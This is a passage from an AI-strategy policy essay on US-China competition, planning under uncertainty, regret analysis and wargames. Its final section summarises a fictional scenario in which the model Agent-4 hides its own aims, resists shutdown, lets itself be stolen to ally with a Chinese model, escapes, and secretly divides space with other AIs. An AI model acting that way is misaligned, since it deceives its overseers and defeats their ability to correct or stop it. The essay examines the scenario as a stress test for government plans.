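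It is also true that safety research improves products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce better-rated ones, came largely from researchers concerned with safety, and it helped make chatbots good enough to sell. Bucknall and colleagues give it as an example of work that raises safety and performance together. A government can't sort research by its label, so it has to estimate both effects. If a finding lowers the chance of a disaster in the rival's laboratory by $\Delta p$, the disaster would cost the sender $H$, the finding speeds the rival up by $m$ months, and each month of lead is worth $v$, then sharing pays when

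$$\Delta p \times H > m \times v.$$

Suppose a finding lowers the risk by two percentage points, with $H = 500$ and $v = 6$. Sharing it has a benefit of 10. If sharing it speeds the rival up by half a month, the loss is 3 and the leader should share it. If it speeds the rival up by two months, the loss is 12 and the leader should withhold it, or share only the part that describes the danger. A government that thinks disaster is unlikely, or would stay inside the rival's borders, will share much less.

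Delaying publication can ease the conflict. A follower seven months behind doesn't need a safety method until its own models reach the level at which the problem appears. If the follower needs three months to build the method into its systems, the leader can wait four months before publishing without harming safety, while the method loses much of its commercial value. *Agreements Have a Clock* includes such a case, in which the follower is committed to using the leader's safety research and the leader keeps learning after passing the critical level itself. Delaying publication fails if the leader has overestimated its lead, because the follower then encounters the problem before it receives the research.

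Companies that coordinate with competitors may also break antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

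The subscribers have to show an agreement, and in 2007 the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough by itself. But if the companies did agree, they couldn't use good intentions as a defence. In 1978 the same court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, who had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The judges refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because they thought that was a question for Congress. An agreement among AI companies to release models more slowly looks similar, since it would give customers less than competition would.

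Most of the exchanges described here carry less antitrust risk than an agreed slowdown. In 2014 the US antitrust authorities said companies could generally share information about cyberattacks, provided they didn't use it to discuss prices or plans. Reports of distillation or of an AI escaping its test environment are similar to cyberattack reports. Joint testing is also fairly safe if each company still decides for itself what to release. In November 2026, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for tests and incident reports. An agreed pace would need a law or a government order, so American officials who want to offer Beijing a slowdown should establish that authority before talks begin.

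## Building a plan that holds in several futures, and testing it

Governments have to commit to spending, laws and alliances now, before they know whether a lead in AI is decisive. Some of the beliefs behind those commitments will turn out to be false. Planners can limit the damage by identifying the beliefs that matter most, monitoring whether they hold, and choosing a plan that gives tolerable results in several futures.

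### Finding what a plan takes for granted

RAND developed assumption-based planning mainly for the US Army's mid- and long-term planning, according to RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*. In Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, planners start with an existing plan and list everything it takes for granted. They then pick out the assumptions that are both "load-bearing", meaning the plan fails without them, and vulnerable to plausible events. For each of these, they choose a signpost, along with a shaping action to make the assumption more likely to hold and a hedging action to prepare for its failure. If a dinner date depends on an unreliable car, to use Dewar's example, taking the car to a mechanic is a shaping action and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action.

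To apply this to AI, suppose Washington plans to keep its lead through chip controls and secrecy, and to use part of that lead to work on safety. Beijing plans to follow closely, copy what it can, and use AI throughout its economy. Both plans are simplified, but each depends on assumptions that could easily fail.

| Plan | Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
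| American lead | Allied suppliers keep enforcing the chip controls | An ally licenses a sale that Washington would refuse | Give allies early access to new models | Protect networks that a better-equipped rival could attack |
| American lead | Chinese progress would slow if American progress did | The gap stays level after American companies cut off distillation | Guard model weights | Agree on a shared pace before slowing down |
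| Chinese pursuit | American companies keep selling their best models | Companies use new models internally for longer before release | Publish open models and papers, so that others have reason to | Build enough computing power for independent research |
| Chinese pursuit | A follower has time to catch up after each release | Chinese developers take longer to match each new American model | Pool chips in fewer laboratories | Make nuclear forces and command systems harder to disable |

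Planners should attach a number and a date to each signpost in advance, or officials will find reasons to ignore it. Washington might decide, for example, to review its plan if China is less than three months behind on two separate indices for two quarters in a row. Some signposts will come late whatever the number, including a widening gap between leader and follower, as in the earlier model, so a government shouldn't watch the gap alone.

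A shaping action that supports one assumption can also undermine another. Chip controls make the American lead more likely to last, but they make Beijing less likely to trust an American offer to slow down together. If the plan needs both the lead and that trust, planners have to weigh one against the other.

Long success makes assumptions hard to see. Dewar says organisations often forget what made a plan work, and the forgotten assumption becomes part of how they do things. In 1987, RAND analysts noticed that a proposed American military doctrine assumed the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The doctrine's writers revised it to address the importance of keeping that lead, which did last. American AI policy could easily contain a similar assumption, because every frontier model since 2023 has been American.

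The method depends on good judgement about which assumptions are vulnerable. Dewar describes a group of American officers who met in 1940 to imagine events that could lead to war. One suggested a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii, and the others dismissed it. A longer list would not have helped, because they misjudged the plausibility of a scenario they had already thought of. A partial remedy is to show the list to people who didn't write the plan, including some who think like the rival. Dewar admits that nobody can easily count the surprises the method has prevented, so the case for it rests mostly on anecdotes from the people who developed it. But it requires few resources, and it works best when the future is very uncertain, because plans then contain more weak assumptions.

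### Eight worlds from three questions

Assumption-based planning tests one plan at a time, but a government also needs to know which plans suit which futures. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026), Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the US government, offer a simple way to sort those futures. They ask whether progress will continue to superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or planning to imitate it. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

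| World | Progress | Catching up | China | Main task for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach and secure the frontier first, perhaps with a new Manhattan Project |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Pace its own development and win trust in American leadership |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Prepare networks, health systems and defences for AI that spreads widely |
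| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| Five | Levels off | Hard | Racing | Support research and industry over many years |
| Six | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Spread the benefits and make systems safe |
| Seven | Levels off | Easy | Racing | Sell or release AI abroad faster than China does |
| Eight | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the default, as in the contest over 5G |

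A policy that makes sense in one future can be wasteful in another. Strict secrecy is very valuable if superintelligence is coming and rivals struggle to copy it. If AI progress levels off and anyone can copy it, Sullivan and Feldman think the United States might do better to release safe versions of its models openly, so that other countries don't build on Chinese ones. The usefulness of export controls also depends on why copying is easy. They are almost useless if China has its own supply of good chips, but they can still delay China if it relies on theft or distillation.

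Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to test each policy against a base case, which is the world they think most likely. Officials should then ask what would prevent the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, which policies work in several worlds, and which ones they could reverse. The government would keep a plan ready for each world, and its intelligence agencies would update the odds of each as evidence came in.

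A base case can be the most likely future and still be improbable. Suppose officials put superintelligence at 60%, easy copying at 60% and a racing China at 40%, and treat the three as independent. The most likely world is then the fourth, in which superintelligence is developed, copying is easy and China isn't racing. Its probability is only 22%, so a government that planned for it alone would have a nearly four in five chance of facing a different world.

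The answers also affect one another, as Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge. They expect China to start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence. Suppose China has a 60% chance of racing if superintelligence is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't, which leaves the overall chance at 40%. The chance of World Four then drops to 14%. World Three, in which superintelligence is coming and China is racing, and World Eight, in which neither is true, tie as the most likely at 22% each. The chance of an outright arms race (World One) rises from 10% to 14%.

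In late 2026, the evidence favoured continued rapid progress but did not settle whether it would reach superintelligence. China had stayed about seven months behind America with roughly a ninth of the computing power, so catching up looked fairly easy, though American models had made it easier. Chinese companies were clearly racing, but Rendall and colleagues found little public sign that the Chinese government was.

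The framework has two gaps that matter for a great power's plan. First, Sullivan and Feldman ask about China's intentions but take America's largely as given, and a planner in Beijing would want an axis for whether Washington is seeking a monopoly. Second, they postpone distinguishing beneficial from dangerous superintelligence to a later version, once superintelligence is clearly within reach. That is too late, because governments have to choose a pace before then, and the right pace depends heavily on whether developers can control what they build.

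### Comparing plans by their regrets

With fewer futures, planners can compare whole plans. The following example uses three. In the first, someone can gain a decisive lead. In the second, rivals reach superintelligence at about the same time. In the third, AI levels off. The first corresponds roughly to superintelligence that is hard to copy, and the second to superintelligence that is easy to copy.

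A government chooses among three plans. It can bid for a monopoly, wait and copy whatever others build, or hedge. Hedging here means staying near the frontier, protecting its networks and model weights, adopting AI widely, talking to its rival, and preparing a crash programme without starting it. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 100. The number in brackets is the regret, the difference between a plan's score and the best score in that future.

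| Plan | Decisive lead | Close arrivals | Plateau | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly bid | 90 (0) | 20 (45) | 40 (35) | 45 |
| Hedge | 60 (30) | 65 (0) | 65 (10) | 30 |
| Wait and copy | 10 (80) | 60 (5) | 75 (0) | 80 |

The hedge is the best plan in only one of the three futures, but it never does badly. A government that wanted to minimize its largest possible regret would choose it.

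One that trusted its forecasts would use probabilities instead. Leave out the plateau for a moment, and let $p$ be the chance that a decisive lead is possible. The bid beats the hedge when

$$90p + 20(1-p) > 60p + 65(1-p),$$

which means $p$ must exceed 60%. If the plateau has a 40% chance, the threshold falls to about 49%, because the bid loses less in a plateau than against a close rival. But a decisive lead would then have to be more than four times as likely as close arrivals, at 49% against 11%. With the independent odds from the previous example, a decisive lead gets 24%, close arrivals 36% and a plateau 40%. The average scores are about 45 for the bid, 64 for the hedge and 54 for waiting.

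Waiting is the riskiest of the three plans for a great power. On these scores, it can't beat the hedge if the chance of a decisive lead is above one in six, whatever the chances of the other futures. Smaller states may score it differently, since they have less to gain from staying near the frontier and would pay more to do so.

The scores are guesses, so planners should check how much each one can change before the answer changes. The thresholds below again leave out the plateau.

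| Change to one score | The bid beats the hedge if a decisive lead is more likely than | Largest regret of the bid | Largest regret of the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 45 | 30 |
| The bid scores 45 against a close rival, because the rival backs down | 40% | 35 | 30 |
| The bid scores −40 against a close rival, because it starts a war | 78% | 105 | 30 |
| The bid scores 70 with a decisive lead, because the winner may lose control of its AI | 82% | 45 | 10 |
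| The hedge scores 40 with a decisive lead, because a hedging state falls behind | 47% | 45 | 50 |

The last row matters most for anyone who favours hedging. If the hedge scores less than 45 in the future where a lead is decisive, the bid has the smaller maximum regret. Advocates of a monopoly can therefore accept the whole method and still favour the bid, by arguing that a state which holds back even slightly will be at the winner's mercy. Their opponents can point to the second-to-last row, where a modest risk of losing control makes the bid much less attractive. The two sides then disagree about two particular numbers, which is more useful than arguing about whether to "win".

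The scores also differ by country. China has far less computing power than the United States, so its bid might score only 50 in the first future, and its hedge perhaps 40. Beijing would then prefer the bid only if it put the probability of a decisive lead above 82%. American planners who assume that China must be trying for a monopoly, because they would in its place, may be wrongly applying American scores to China.

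A well-known flaw of using regret to compare plans is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the ranking. Suppose an aide adds a terrible fourth plan, total wartime mobilisation, that scores 110 with a decisive lead, −100 against a close rival and 0 in a plateau. The best score in the first future is now 110, so the hedge's largest regret rises to 50, while the bid's stays at 45. The bid now looks safer, although neither plan has changed. A planner should be suspicious if the ranking depends on an extreme option, and should compare the average scores as well.

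The ability to change course can also make a hedge more valuable. Suppose the government switches to a bid whenever its signposts indicate a decisive lead, and a late bid scores 80 if the lead is real and 20 if the rival turns out to be close. If the signposts detect 80% of decisive leads and give a false alarm in 20% of other cases, this flexible plan scores 76 with a decisive lead and 56 with close arrivals. With the plateau left out, it beats a fixed hedge only if a decisive lead is more than 36% likely. If false alarms fall to 5%, that threshold drops to about 12%. Better intelligence can therefore be worth more than a larger programme, and a government with poor signposts may do better not to switch.

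Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is roughly this kind of hedge. They think an all-out race driven by belief in a lasting first-mover advantage is a serious danger to the United States, and they would put more effort into withstanding shocks. RAND rightly notes that some steps that seem infeasible or unnecessary today will look obvious in hindsight. But many steps that governments were right not to take also seemed infeasible or unnecessary, so the table needs a column for the futures where the alarm was false.

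### What governments were doing in late 2026

The American government had no single plan of this kind. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), titled "Winning the Race", calls for lighter regulation, more data centres and power, and exports of American AI to allies. That November, the White House ordered the Energy Department to build an AI platform for science using federal data and computing power. But Washington also agreed to the sale of H200 chips to China, and in June 2026 it briefly barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. Selling strong chips makes sense if copying is easy and the real contest is for customers, while keeping foreigners from the models makes sense if secrecy works. The two policies weaken each other, so combining them doesn't hedge between those possibilities.

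Sullivan and Feldman point out that the US government doesn't own the leading AI laboratories or decide what they build, and that many of them are betting on superintelligence. Private investors have therefore largely chosen which future the United States plans around. The government can still influence that choice through permits, purchases, export rules and immigration, but it can't easily shift money from giant training runs to adoption or network defence.

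Congress was considering stronger control. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. These powers would give a hedging government much better signposts. However, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and at the pace METR measured, models' time horizons would grow 32-fold in that time.

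China's published policy puts more weight on adoption. In August 2025 its State Council set targets under an "AI Plus" programme for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. This plan works well if AI progress plateaus and reasonably well if rivals stay close. It protects China much less if someone gains a decisive lead, which may be why Beijing also spends heavily on domestic chips. China is hedging abroad too. It has ambitions to build an alternative set of institutions for governing AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

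Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", and the US government announced a channel for AI incidents. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to China's account of the talks, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

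This understanding is broader than the one Presidents Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also much vaguer. Voice of America noted that it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side had explained how it would work. A person counts as "involved" whether they approve a hundred AI-chosen targets an hour or study each one for a day. The agreement also doesn't cover the pace of AI research, where a monopoly or a loss of control would begin.

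Still, talks like these take few resources and are a useful part of a hedge, because a channel that both sides have already used would be valuable in any of the three futures. A planner could set two signposts for them: the two governments publish a common text, or one of them reports an incident through the channel before the press does. If neither has happened after a year, a plan that depends on quick communication in a crisis rests on an assumption that has failed.

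Britain can't bid for a monopoly, so it mostly has to choose between hedging and waiting. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 recommended expanding the computing power available to public researchers at least twentyfold by 2030, and its AI Security Institute gives it unusually good access to new models. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the Prime Minister's Office, said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

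Disclosure and independent checks are the most useful of those four, since they would help governments notice both a runaway lead and a dangerous accident. Unlike a coalition of middle powers, the G20 includes the United States and China. But it works by consensus, so either superpower could reduce the compact to general principles. Britain should probably decide in advance which part it would pursue with a smaller group if that happened. A common form for reporting incidents would be a good choice, because it would be useful even if only some members adopted it.

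### Rehearsing decisions

Governments use exercises to find problems that a table of scores can't show, such as two ministries each expecting the other to act, or nobody knowing how to check a company's claim. In these exercises, people play officials or executives, receive news of a crisis and decide what to do.

| Exercise | Players and length | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Usually four teams, for four to five hours | A race among governments and AI companies |
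| RAND, Two Moonshots | Six runs of about two hours | China starts an AGI programme, then an American company says it has AGI |
| RAND, Viral Uplift | Ten runs with 119 participants | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic |
| RAND Europe | Three runs, each with 15 to 20 senior officials | Criminals exploit a state-backed model, then an open rival appears |

The game Intelligence Rising comes closest to simulating competitive coexistence. Teams typically play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). A shorter version takes about three hours, but Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that attempts to shorten it further had failed. The creators also built an online version but found in-person games more instructive.

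*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games over four years. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Cybersecurity was very important. These observations support building agreements that can survive some cheating. But they come from the recollections of facilitators, some of whom had designed the game, and they partly reflect its design.

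RAND's series is much larger. By the time the first results came out in late 2025, the team had completed 52 runs across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, who works on the series. At two hours each, that is about 13 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds. The exercises aim to prepare people for decisions, and Girven says they don't aim to predict.

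In the Two Moonshots scenario, players read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support. Predd and colleagues report that players often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those who worried more about humanity's safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

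The players had all read the same reports, so their split came from the different views of AGI they already held. A real president could get opposite advice from two equally expert groups, depending on who attended. A government could reduce this risk by asking each adviser to write down, before the discussion, how likely they think a decisive lead and a loss of control are. Players also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last. No agency can yet provide that estimate, which is the hardest one in the regret table to make.

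Competition between developers changed the problem that officials faced in the European exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how senior officials, playing cabinet members, first dealt with FlowGPT, a fictional model that their own government had funded and that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had some power over its developer, though using it meant admitting a failure and harming a national champion. That power became useless when an open-weight competitor appeared with equal abilities and few safeguards.

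The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold. They had no independent way to assess the model and relied on what its developer chose to tell them. International talks were too slow to help. Shamir and colleagues report that specific advice to the organisations most at risk seemed more useful than either silence or a broad public warning. Governments can act on all these findings without believing any forecast about AGI. They can agree on thresholds, hire testers and find their weakest networks now, and each step helps in all three futures.

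Other exercises cover dangers that a rivalry could make worse. The pandemic scenario in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) involves several states and other groups as well as an accidental release of the virus. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the scenario in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* four times with a simulated committee of the National Security Council. Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted the full-day workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios*, which included people from government, business and universities.

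Planners can't use these games to estimate how likely an event is. Even patterns within the games are less firm than they look. If all six groups in an exercise made the same choice, the standard 95% lower bound on the share of similar groups that would do so is only 61%. With 43 out of 43, the bound is 93%, but it applies only to people playing that game under its rules. Players don't risk losing real elections or soldiers. Americans who play China may act out their existing beliefs about it, and a facilitator who wants to keep the game lively has reason to keep adding crises.

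Designers could learn more from exercises if they changed one thing at a time. For example, RAND could tell half of its groups that China is two months behind and the other half that it is twelve months behind. If both halves recommended the same policy, the size of the lead would matter less to officials than most strategies assume. Designers could also have Chinese specialists play both sides, or run the same scenario in Beijing and compare the results.

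### A written test with several companies

A written scenario can follow one line of events for longer than an afternoon's game and show each step. AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is useful here because it changes an earlier story, *AI 2027*, in which one American company dominates. In the new version, the leader, OpenBrain, has two American rivals only a month behind, and China's DeepCent trails by more than six months. The other main change is that OpenBrain's most advanced model, Agent-4, resists attempts to shut it down.

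China steals one American model early in 2027 and closes much of the gap. OpenBrain's model Agent-4 secretly has its own aims, and it lets a second theft succeed so it can ally with the Chinese model. Nobody at OpenBrain notices. After a whistleblower reveals evidence against Agent-4, the US government has Agent-4 and Elara-3, a rival company's model, test each other. The results are unclear to human scientists, but the President orders Agent-4 shut down. American intelligence then finds that China has pulled ahead, and Washington moves most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elara-3's owner.

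Agent-4 escapes, spreads copies of itself online and offers to help dozens of governments. The United States responds by setting aside 15% of its AI computing power for countries that accept inspections. More than a dozen countries refuse, including India and Brazil, because the offer would leave them dependent on Washington. Iran attacks an American-owned data centre in the Gulf. The three AI systems then negotiate a treaty that at first requires shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. Two of the systems secretly secure three quarters of outer space for themselves.

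The story is a good test of the plans in the regret table, despite its strange ending. A bid for monopoly assumes that the leader can guard its weights, but in the story the guarded model itself lets the thieves in. The bid also assumes that signposts will give warning, but the only visible sign of the second theft is a sudden improvement in China's models weeks later. A government could prepare for this by not relying on a model to protect the systems that hold that model's weights.

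Competition among the American companies makes each reluctant to slow down, and commercial pressure leads one to release a model whose faulty software update kills four hospital patients. But those deaths and rising unemployment make the public and the government more alert before the greater danger appears. When the government has to shut down the leading model, it can turn to another. With a single national project, it would have had to choose between keeping a dangerous system and falling far behind.

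The value of having several developers depends on whether a good system can contain a bad one. Suppose each of three companies independently has a 40% chance of building a system that remains under control. The chance that at least one succeeds is 78%, but the chance that at least one fails is 94%. Adding more developers raises both chances. According to AI Futures, a trustworthy system can work openly with people and has the truth on its side, while a hostile one can break laws and exploit any field where attack is easier than defence.

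The treaty also depends on preparation, since its inspections and hardware checks work only because people had invested in them before the crisis. Governments could fund this work now as a hedge. It has some value even if the rest of the story is wrong, because the same tools would help verify an ordinary agreement on pace.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped shape the scenario, finds its sequence of upheaval and grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic. Its main writer was more hopeful about alignment than the rest of the team, and chose the branch where the treaty holds largely because it was easier to work out than a world war. A reader objected that the public would forget four hospital deaths within days. If so, the American government would never get the early warning that helps it in the story.

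Kokotajlo takes the fast ending seriously anyway, because similar events often occur in the exercises his group runs. This is weak support if the players and the writers share the same picture of how AI will develop, since the exercises and the scenario would then reflect the same assumption. A better test would be to give the scenario to planners who expect a plateau, or to officials in Beijing, and ask where they would have acted differently. If a change they make would lead to another ending, the plan depends on an assumption it may not state.
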